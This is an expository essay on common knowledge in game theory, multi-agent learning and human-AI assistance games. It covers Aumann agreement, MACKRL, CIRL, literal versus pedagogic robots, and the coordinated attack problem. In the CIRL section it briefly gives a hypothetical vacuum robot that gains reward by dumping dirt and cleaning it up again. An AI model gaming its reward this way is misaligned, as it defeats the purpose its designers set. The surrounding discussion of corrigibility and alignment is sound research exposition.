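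In a finite model, the exchange has to end. Aaronson explains that each informative announcement splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, and split cells never rejoin because the agents forget nothing. A finite set of states therefore allows only finitely many splits. Once neither agent can learn anything more from the other's announcements, their posteriors are common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that these posteriors are equal.

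The exchange can still be long and look strange. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case where the agents repeat two different opinions for n rounds and then suddenly agree. In another example, the agents announce 1/4 four times in a row, apparently in agreement, and then both move to 3/4. In *Rational Dialogues* they prove that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two rational agents, provided that whenever one declares certainty, the other immediately agrees. An observer with only the transcript therefore cannot tell from a run of equal numbers that the agents have finished.

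Agents can agree and still be wrong. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, works through a case with seven states in which two scientists start by assigning an event probabilities of 6/7 and 5/7. They exchange these and move to 7/9 and 15/17. After a second exchange they agree on 7/9, even though the event is false in the example's actual state.

Agents can also agree without having pooled their evidence. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each secretly roll a fair die. Whatever they roll, each gives a probability of 1/6 to the two dice matching, so announcing this number reveals nothing. If both rolled a six, they will agree on 1/6 forever, although if one said "six", the other would know that the dice match. The reviewer adds that such cases are rare in a certain sense, because if the dice are even slightly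 biased, the announced probability reveals the roll.

Approximate agreement may be enough for practical agents, and it takes less communication. Two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε with high probability by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows. In AI safety, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues that existing approaches to alignment implicitly rely on mutual updating, common knowledge and convergence under a shared framework, and formalises alignment as a problem of reaching agreement.

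### What players need for an equilibrium

Common knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality does not guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game of Chicken, two drivers each choose whether to swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, she gets 2 and the other gets 4. A driver does best to go straight if she thinks the other will swerve with probability above 2/3. If both drivers think so, they crash, even though each acted rationally given her beliefs.

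Game theorists call strategies "rationalizable" if they are compatible with common knowledge of payoffs and rationality. In Chicken, every combination of the two strategies is rationalizable. Deriving an equilibrium therefore requires a further assumption about what the players know of one another's actions or beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger looked for the weakest assumptions that would suffice. They count a player as knowing something if she gives it probability 1, and they call the probabilities she assigns to the others' actions her conjecture.

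| Case | Payoffs | Rationality | Actions or conjectures | Common prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players know one another's actions | Each knows her own | True, but nobody need know it | Everyone knows the actions | Not needed |
| Two players, uncertain about actions | Everyone knows them | Everyone knows it | Everyone knows the conjectures | Not needed |
| Three or more players, uncertain about actions | Everyone knows them | Everyone knows it | Common knowledge of the conjectures | Needed |

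In the first case, each player is rational and knows what the others will do, so her action is a best reply to theirs and the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium. In one example, two players, Rowena and Colin, are in equilibrium even though Rowena thinks Colin is as likely to be irrational as rational.

When players are uncertain about one another's actions, the equilibrium is between their conjectures. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose action a. He knows that she is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, so a must be a best reply to that conjecture. The same is true of any action Rowena thinks Colin might choose, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium. The argument uses only level-one knowledge, which is what each player knows directly about the other.

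With a third player, this is no longer enough. Suppose Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match, and Colin wins if they don't. Matt can either bet that the coins will match, which pays him 3 if they do and nothing otherwise, or take a guaranteed 2. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt should take the 2.

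Aumann and Brandenburger construct a situation in which Matt rationally bets that the coins match. He has a clue about whether they do, but how to read it depends on something that Rowena and Colin know and he doesn't. He thinks a match has a probability of 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25, more than the 2 he would get by declining it. He still thinks that each coin, taken by itself, is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the others agree. The players have a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and all three know one another's conjectures. But these beliefs about the individual players do not form an equilibrium, because Matt would do better to take the 2 if the coins were independent.

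The three players lack common knowledge of their conjectures. The same failure occurs in extended versions of the example that give them any finite level of mutual knowledge of the conjectures. If the conjectures are common knowledge and there is a common prior, everyone must have the same conjecture about any given player and must treat the other players' actions as independent. Without a common prior, even common knowledge of the conjectures is not enough.

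These results led Aumann and Brandenburger to retract the claim that the model must be common knowledge. Their own framework, which lists the players' possible types and beliefs, is common knowledge among the players, but they regard it as a language for describing a situation, not a fact about the world. So the general argument that game theory makes no sense without common knowledge of the game fails. Their replacement conditions for equilibrium are still demanding, since it is hard to know what another person thinks one will do. Their example of someone who could know this is a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little.

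More common knowledge can even leave agents worse off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Centipede game, Alan and Fiona take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. If Alan stops at once, each gets 1, and if both always continue, each gets 3. But whoever moves last would gain by stopping, so the other player should stop one move earlier, and by repeating this reasoning Alan concludes that he should stop immediately. In a four-move game, this reasoning requires only a few levels of knowledge about rationality and the game.

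Suppose instead that rationality and the game are common knowledge, and that Alan continues anyway. Fiona has seen a move that should have been impossible, so it is unclear what she should expect him to do next. Cristina Bicchieri and others have argued from this that players can have too many levels of knowledge for the backward reasoning to work. Aumann argued in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality does imply the outcome that backward reasoning predicts, and Dekel and Gul's survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists papers on both sides. The dispute is partly about how a rational player should revise her beliefs after seeing something she was certain could not happen.

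### A coordinator who sees only what everyone sees

The drivers in Chicken can do better if a friend, Ron, advises them. Ron hides a pea under one of three shells. Depending on the shell, he advises both drivers to swerve, or only the first, or only the second, and he tells each driver only her own part. If the drivers have common knowledge of how he chooses, each does best to follow his advice. They never crash, and each gets 3 on average. Aumann called this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium.

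Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed a related idea for teams in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2013). They divide each agent's information into a common part, which all the agents have, and a private part. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the common part. Because an agent's best action may depend on private data that the coordinator doesn't have, the coordinator gives each agent a rule that specifies an action for every possible value of that data.

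Suppose two robots are clearing a warehouse, and each has a sensor that shows red or green. The coordinator gives the first robot the rule "turn left on red and right on green". If everyone then sees the robot turn left, the coordinator can infer that its sensor showed red. If the rule were "turn left whatever the sensor shows", the same movement would reveal nothing about the sensor. For the same reason, Ben learns from Ann's second announcement but not from her first. What an action reveals depends on what the agent would have done with other data, and the coordinator knows what the robot would have done because it wrote the rule.

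The coordinator's problem has only one decision-maker, so standard methods for a single agent with incomplete information can solve it. Its hidden state is the state of the world together with all the private data, its actions are sets of rules, and its observations are whatever new information becomes common. Any set of policies for the team corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator and vice versa, so an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives optimal policies for the team.

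The system doesn't need an actual coordinator when it runs. Every agent has the common information, so each can work out which rules the coordinator would issue and then apply its own rule to its private data. This works only if all the agents start with the same model and solve it in the same way, including how they break ties. If one robot misses something that the others take to be common, it may calculate different rules and misread the others' movements from then on.

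The main obstacle is the number of possible rules. An agent with two actions and 20 possible values of private data has 2²⁰ possible rules, more than a million, and the coordinator must choose one for every agent at every step. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that Nayyar and colleagues offer no way to scale the method to problems with many dimensions.

### Learning to use common knowledge

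Schroeder de Witt and colleagues designed MACKRL, a learning algorithm that uses common knowledge without calculating what a coordinator would do. Its central component, the common-knowledge function, takes one agent's own history and any data the designer gave all the agents in advance, and returns the part of the history that is common knowledge in a given group. Every member of the group gets the same result from its own history.

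Any fixed rule that uses only this result therefore gives every member the same answer. A group can choose a joint action, such as "you attack on the left while I attack on the right", without communicating, because each member computes the whole joint action and carries out its own part. If the rule involves chance, the members also need a shared random seed, a starting number that makes their random number generators produce the same sequence.

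Larger groups generally have less common knowledge. A single agent has "common knowledge" of its whole history, whereas all the agents together may have hardly any. MACKRL deals with this by arranging its policies in a tree:

1. A pair selector uses what is common knowledge among all the agents to divide them into pairs.
2. For each pair, a controller uses what is common knowledge between those two agents, and either chooses a joint action or delegates.
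3. If it delegates, each agent chooses its own action using everything it has observed.

With 11 agents, there are 10,395 ways to form pairs. A version that needs less computation considers only a random selection of these and performs somewhat worse.

In many of the applications Schroeder de Witt and colleagues have in mind, common knowledge comes from sight. Suppose agents A and B can see each other, and a third agent, C, can see both of them but neither can see C. If everyone's range of vision is common knowledge, A and B can each work out which objects the other sees. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that when all members of a group can see one another, everything they all see is common knowledge among them. If even one member cannot see another, the group has no common knowledge of this kind. C sees everything A and B see, but cannot take part in a joint action with them because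 they don't know it is there. The proof assumes that an agent sees each object either perfectly or not at all.

Their first experiment separates knowing something from having common knowledge of it. A coin toss decides which of two games a pair of agents will play. In some rounds, both agents see the result and learn from a signal that the other sees it too. In the other rounds, each agent may or may not see the result, independently of the other. The experimenters varied how often the signal appeared but kept each agent's chance of seeing the result at 75%.

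Independent learners did equally well however often the signal appeared, while agents that used only common knowledge improved steadily as the signal appeared more often. MACKRL matched the independent learners when there was no common knowledge, and did better than both whenever some but not all of the observed results were common knowledge. A central controller with access to both agents' observations set the upper limit. Since each agent saw the result equally often throughout, the improvement must have come from what the agents knew about each other's information.

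The experimenters then added noise by randomly flipping the signal each agent received. The agents no longer had true common knowledge, and might calculate different probabilities for the same joint action. The shared random seed makes them less likely to choose different joint actions as a result. Suppose there are two joint actions, and one agent gives the first a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.7. If they draw separately, they will choose different joint actions 46% of the time. If they use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each chooses the first action when the number is below its own probability, they will differ only 10% of the time. MACKRL's performance fell gradually as the noise increased, but this was in one small game, and a single mismatch could do far more harm elsewhere.

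The second set of experiments used battles in the game StarCraft II, where each unit has a limited field of view. On three maps, MACKRL learned faster and performed better by the end of training than an otherwise similar algorithm that did not use common knowledge. It also learned faster than QMIX, then the leading method on those maps, but finished at about the same level. The pair controllers learned to delegate in most situations where few enemies were in the pair's common knowledge, and to choose joint actions when many were. This pattern is more direct evidence than the win rates that the controllers were using common knowledge.

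Later work has made the StarCraft results less impressive. The MACKRL experiments on these maps left out independent learners because they were known to do badly. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that a newer independent algorithm matched or beat the leading joint methods on the same benchmark. Ellis and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that agents could win a fair number of battles in many of the original benchmark's scenarios using only the time step. A task that agents can do without using their other observations is a poor test of whether they need common knowledge, so the coin-toss game remains the better evidence.

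Deep learning researchers have also used the coordinator idea. *Bayesian Action Decoder* (2019), by Foerster and colleagues, applied an approximate version to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. As in the warehouse, a player can learn something about the hidden cards from her partner's move because both know the rule the partner is following.

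## What do models of human-AI assistance assume, and what happens when it is false?

Someone who designs every agent on a team can make their policies fit together, but no one programs the person an AI assistant works with. The main formal model of this relationship, the assistance game, still treats the person and the assistant as a team, and its best solutions depend on each knowing how the other will act.

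### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted machines to pursue what people want without anyone having to specify it correctly in advance. Written objectives easily go wrong. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. It assumes that she acts efficiently, as if no robot were watching. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee might stop to show it where the spare supplies are, which is a slow way to get a cup of coffee and a good way to teach. The assistance game allows for this by making the human a player. It is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, in which:

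- S is the set of states of the world.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions if the true parameter is θ.
- P₀ is a prior over the initial state and θ.
- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

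The game begins with a random draw of the initial state and θ from P₀. Both players know this prior, but only the human sees θ. From then on, both see the state, choose actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it, without separate instructions to do so.

### Where common knowledge comes in

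An optimal policy pair gives the highest expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observes θ. To find it, the researchers use Nayyar and colleagues' imaginary coordinator, who here sees everything except θ. Since θ is the only private data, the coordinator's problem is far smaller than in most Dec-POMDPs. There is always an optimal pair in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, and the human's policy depends only on those two things and θ.

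So the human has to act on the robot's belief, which she cannot see. She can calculate it if she knows the robot's prior and how it interprets her actions. The definition requires only that both players know the prior, which is the first level of knowledge. To calculate the robot's belief, the human must also know that the robot has this prior, which is the second level. To interpret an action she chose using that calculation, the robot must know that she knows this, which is the third.

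These levels hold automatically inside the model. The tuple is the same in every run, so it is common knowledge for the same reason that the number of processors is. Some later models state the assumption explicitly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats assistance as a signalling game in which the human's type includes both her tastes and how far she falls short of perfect rationality, and assumes that all the game's parameters are common knowledge.

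Even if the whole game were common knowledge, the players would not know from this alone which policies to follow. Suppose a person wants either paperclips or staples, and can communicate with a robot only by pressing one of two unlabelled buttons. In one optimal pair of policies the left button means paperclips, and in another it means staples. If she follows the first and the robot follows the second, the robot will always make the wrong thing. The coordinator avoids this by choosing both policies.

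Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the problem and distinguish computing an optimal policy pair from solving the game, because a real robot must deal with uncertainty about what its partner will do. They leave the case of several optimal pairs to future work. Their method assumes that someone can program both players to follow a set policy, an assumption they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the optimal pair might still help train people to be better teachers.

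### What a person gains by knowing how the robot learns

In one of their examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to make whatever she likes best concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

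More generally, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The second option is better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). A person who didn't know how the robot would react could not work out these thresholds, and might reasonably make two staples.

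Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions on a grid. A simulated human who took the robot's learning algorithm into account taught it significantly more than one who simply collected as much reward as possible. The simulated teacher knew the algorithm because the experimenters had written it into her policy.

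They expect experienced users to start teaching in this way. But a robot that takes each demonstration as an attempt to collect reward would then have a false model of its users. A designer could instead program the robot to expect teaching, but some users might not be teaching.

### Literal and pedagogic partners

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of these mistakes is worse. They define four kinds of player:

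- A literal human simply pursues her objective.
- A literal robot assumes that the human is literal.
- A pedagogic human chooses her actions to teach a literal robot.
- A pedagogic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic.

In their illustration, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both humans take the pavement.

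Suppose the robot initially assigns probability 1/2 to the grass being allowed, and then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, because half of people take the pavement even when the grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot lowers it to 0, because a person trying to teach it would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. If the person is pedagogic, the literal robot updates in the right direction but remains too uncertain. If she is literal, she may have taken the pavement even though the grass is allowed, in which case the pedagogic robot is certain of something false.

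The asymmetry is general. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff they share. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does.
2. H₁ is by definition at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is.
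3. R₀ is by definition the best response to H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does.

The second step requires only that the human do no worse with a literal robot than she would by ignoring it, so she doesn't have to teach perfectly. Therefore, in any game where the players share a payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

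If a designer doesn't know what her users are like, the ranking is a reason to choose the literal robot only as a precaution, because both of its possible payoffs lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst. Which robot does better on average depends on how many users teach and how much the robots' payoffs differ in each case.

### A test with 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Each participant moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Its tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point.

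In the experiment's literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. Participants in the pedagogic condition also earned the points a learner scored on a different grid after seeing their demonstration. They were more likely than the literal group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. Milli and Dragan then gave the demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic robot, and measured how often each robot identified which of the eight reward functions was correct.

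As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with pedagogic ones. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, but the experiment does show that the pedagogic robot lost its expected advantage with the people it was designed for.

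The theorem rules this out if people teach in the way the pedagogic robot is designed for, and the pedagogic robot was better in simulations where they did. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of real participants in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

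This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. The participants must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified. Giving the robot a more accurate model, in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions, did not help.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want. Suppose people take some action only when they have one particular goal. The robot can identify the goal from that action whether or not its model is right about how often people take it. A model that gets this frequency right will score well on prediction, but it may still be wrong about the ambiguous actions, where the robot needs the model to infer the goal.

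### When a literal robot cannot understand

Literal robots have a different weakness. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a person may have no way to tell a literal robot what she wants, however rational it assumes her to be.

In their example, the human and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The reward is 1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one. The robot's prior probability for the wide shape is 0.25.

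In a hypothetical group of 80 users, 20 want the wide shape, and if they are literal they all put their block at the side. The other 60 want the tall shape, and since they can start with either block, about 30 of them put their block at the side. So when the robot sees a block at the side, the probability that the user wants the wide shape is 20/50, or 0.4. The robot builds the wide shape only if this probability is above 0.5, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape.

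If the user puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and puts its block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way. If a literal robot's prior for the wide shape is b, its probability for that shape can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below 0.5 whenever b is below 1/3. More generally, the limit appears when every action a literal person might take for one goal is also one she might take for another.

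A pedagogic robot, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call pragmatic, avoids the limit. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. She loses nothing by signaling this way, since both blocks are useful for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting pair of policies is optimal in games of this type, where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by using it. They also prove that neither player could do better by changing only their own policy.

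From the rewards in the example, one can work out how each pairing does when the prior is 0.25 and the robot always takes what it considers the best action:

| Human | Robot | Reward if she wants wide | Reward if she wants tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

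The averages fit Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of users are pedagogic, and the literal robot does better if fewer are. Far more than a third of the people in the grid experiment were pedagogic, yet the pedagogic robot gained nothing. But people can surprise the robot in many more ways when choosing a route across a grid than when choosing between two places for a block.

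Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give another reason to prefer pedagogic robots, and it doesn't depend on how accurately the robot models people. A pedagogic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome. In their example, she can get either shape whatever the prior, whereas a literal robot can leave her unable to get the wide one. They connect this control with corrigibility, people's ability to correct a machine's behaviour.

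The last row of the table shows the limits of this argument. A literal user who wants the tall shape has a 50% chance of putting her block at the side and getting the wide one. She could prevent this by putting the block on top, but she has no reason to think the position matters. The pedagogic robot offers more control, but only to a user who knows or discovers how it interprets her actions. With the literal robot, a user who wants the wide shape lacks that control even if she knows exactly how the robot works.

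### What the person has to know about the robot

In both analyses, the pedagogic human assumes that her robot is literal. When the robot is pedagogic, she is wrong, but this does no harm in the building game, because the action that would best inform a literal robot is also her best action with a pedagogic one. The pair needs only a few levels of knowledge. She has to know how a literal robot with this prior would respond, and the robot has to know that she reasons this way.

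In the building game, these levels still require her to think that the literal robot sometimes takes an action it considers second best. If she wants the wide shape and expects a moderate amount of this noise (a noise parameter of 1), she expects a reward of about 0.80 from putting her block at the side and −0.24 from putting it on top. If she wants the tall shape, she expects about 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top.

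If she instead thinks the literal robot never errs, the two actions look equally good to her whichever shape she wants, so she has no reason to send the signal the pedagogic robot expects. As the noise decreases, the difference in reward between the actions shrinks, and she has to be more sensitive to notice it. Oddly, a more reliable robot would therefore give her less reason to communicate clearly.

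Neither study tested what people believe about a robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac used only simulations. The teachers in Milli and Dragan's data thought another person would learn from their demonstrations, and they never saw how either robot responded. Their behaviour is therefore good evidence that people don't teach the way the model predicts, but weaker evidence about users who have got used to a particular robot.

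### Replacing shared policies with a model of people

One alternative is to stop assuming that the person knows anything about the assistant's policy. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) uses a fixed model of how people behave and trains an assistant to be the best response to it. The person becomes part of the assistant's environment, so the assistance game becomes a problem with the assistant as the only decision-maker.

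In their task, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a plan that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. During training, the assistant learns to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for useful moves.

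How well the assistant works now depends on its model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using recordings of five people building houses, half the time alone and half the time with an experienced player as their assistant. Two models were designed to build the house as efficiently as possible. They predicted people's actions far less accurately than the others, and one finished the house in ten minutes, by which time people had built 80% of it. Three models imitated the recordings. They predicted people's actions well, but small errors accumulated, and even the best of them had built only 41% of the house after ten minutes.

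The remaining three combined imitation with planning and matched people reasonably well on both counts. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the one trained on all the recordings, which had built 75% of the house after ten minutes.

They then tested the assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant that imitated a human expert's recorded actions scored 1.7, and a human expert scored 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions to build the house with the new assistant than on their own. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

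A person and an assistant can therefore work together usefully without common knowledge of each other's policies, though they still share much other information, since both can see the building. The designer now assumes that real users resemble the model of the person. She can check this against recordings and then in a trial, whereas it is much harder to check that people have common knowledge of an optimal policy pair. But because the model is fixed, the assistant is not guaranteed to do well with someone who changes how they build as they learn what it can do.

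### Learning to cooperate without a shared language

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), both players learn from experience instead. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both see the resulting reward. They start with no shared language, so her actions mean nothing in particular to the assistant at first.

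The measure of success is regret, which is how far the players' total reward falls short of a benchmark. The natural benchmark is the reward from the best fixed pair of policies they could have chosen with hindsight. Finding that pair can be too hard, even for a single planner who controls both players, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a fraction 1 − 1/e of its reward, or about 63%. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Common knowledge would not remove this limit, because it comes from the difficulty of the calculation.

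Lack of prior agreement is a separate problem. If the players agree on a code before the first round, their regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(1/2). Without a code, their regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) under the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, total regret over 10,000 rounds would be 100 with a code and 1,000 without one, an average loss per round of 1% and 10% of the maximum reward. In both cases the average loss tends to zero, so the players can do without an agreed code if they have enough time. Nobody yet knows whether they could learn as fast without one.

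The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it has received. For each human action, it learns separately which response works best, and it keeps adapting in case this changes. The human runs an algorithm that plans for both of them, follows her half of the plan, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. If the two have agreed on a code, she can announce each change by spelling out the assistant's new policy in a sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

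Instead of prior agreement, the results assume that the human follows a particular planning algorithm, which is a demanding requirement. They also assume that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. In the Minecraft experiment, the assistant had this information during training but not when it helped real people, and many users of real assistants would struggle to provide it.

### Agreement without a common prior

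Each approach so far starts the assistant off with a correct prior, a realistic model of people or accurate feedback. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked more generally how long capable agents take to coordinate with people, and when this is computationally feasible. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, criticises the assistance game for implicitly assuming a common prior, and drops that assumption.

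In this framework, N agents, some of them human, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective has up to D possible states of the world and a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, with high probability, their expectations of this value end up within ε of each other. They exchange messages about their current expectations, much as Ann and Ben did, but they may start from different priors.

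Nayebi's procedure has two stages. The agents first exchange messages until they can construct a single prior that fits all their current beliefs, which takes on the order of N²D messages per objective. They then all adopt this prior and continue as in earlier work on the agreement theorem. The agents can thus reach a common prior by communicating, but with two agents, one objective and a million states, the first stage alone could take on the order of four million messages. The second stage is also harder to guarantee when one of the agents is a person, because a designer can program only a machine to adopt the constructed prior.

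Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however clever the agents are. Ten agents may therefore need 25 times as many bits as two, and doubling the number of objectives doubles the requirement. Nayebi concludes that people should align AI systems with a short list of agreed values, since encoding all human values would be intractable.

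The framework still makes one strong assumption, that all the agents' partitions are common knowledge. Ben had to know Ann's partition to learn from her announcements, but it is hard to see how a person could know a large neural network's partition, or how the network could know the person's.

The assumption does little to weaken the lower bound. Nayebi presents the model as a best case, so if agreement is hard even for agents who understand each other's information perfectly, it should be no easier for real ones. The assumption matters more for the procedure for reaching agreement, because agents who are wrong about one another's partitions may draw false conclusions from the messages.

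Aumann defends the assumption by arguing that a full description of a state includes what everyone learns in it. This may be harmless in a proof that agents will eventually agree. But describing everyone's information as well as the world takes far more states, and the number of messages in Nayebi's first stage grows in proportion to the number of states.

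## Can agents create common knowledge by sending messages?

When Ann and Ben took turns announcing their opinions, each announcement arrived and both knew it had. In real systems, messages can get lost or arrive late. Halpern and Moses worked out how this affects common knowledge, starting from a puzzle about two generals.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet. General A wants both divisions to attack the next day, but neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The journey normally takes an hour, but the messenger may get lost or captured. On this night he gets through every time. How long will it take the generals to arrange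 the attack?

Agents can't create common knowledge by sending messages if the messages might not arrive. Suppose A sends the message "attack at dawn" and B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and she knows that B won't attack without it, so she won't attack until she hears back. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So B needs an acknowledgement of his acknowledgement, and so on without end.

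| Messages that have arrived | What the latest one adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B knows the plan | A does not know that B knows it |
| 2 | A knows that B knows it | B does not know that A knows this |
| 3 | B knows that A knows that B knows it | A does not know that B knows this |

Jim Gray introduced the problem in 1978 in lecture notes on database operating systems, though Moses (1986), in *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, treats it as part of the field's folklore. Leslie Lamport recalls, in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, that Gray's problem was sometimes called the Chinese Generals Problem. Lamport borrowed the generals for his own problem, in which some of them may be traitors.

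Yemini and Cohen proved in 1979 that no number of acknowledgements is enough. The generals' protocol is correct if it never leads one of them to attack alone. Suppose a correct protocol leads them to attack after n messages have arrived.

1. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so she would also attack if it had got lost.
2. Because the protocol is correct, the other general would attack in that case too.
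3. The generals would therefore attack after only n − 1 messages had arrived.
4. Repeating the argument removes the messages one at a time, until the generals attack although no message has arrived. This is impossible, because they had no plan and B has heard nothing.

Yemini and Cohen complained that proofs like theirs were cumbersome and said that better formal tools should make them shorter. Halpern and Moses offered reasoning about knowledge as such a tool.

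### Why no finite level of knowledge is enough

Their version first shows that the generals can attack only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and assume that each general's protocol determines his actions from what he has seen so far.

1. Suppose both generals attack at some point in a run. At any other point that A cannot tell apart from this one, she has seen the same things, so she attacks there too.
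2. The protocol is correct, so B also attacks at that other point.
3. ψ is therefore true at every point A cannot rule out, which means that she knows ψ. By the same argument, so does B.
4. So ψ implies Eψ at every point of every run, and by the induction rule ψ implies Cψ.

This is the same argument that showed two people have common knowledge of their handshake. Neither person can shake hands alone, and the correctness of the protocol likewise ensures that no agent can act alone.

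If the first k messages arrive, the generals have level-k mutual knowledge of the plan, so with luck they can reach any finite level. A high level, such as 100, might therefore seem good enough in practice.

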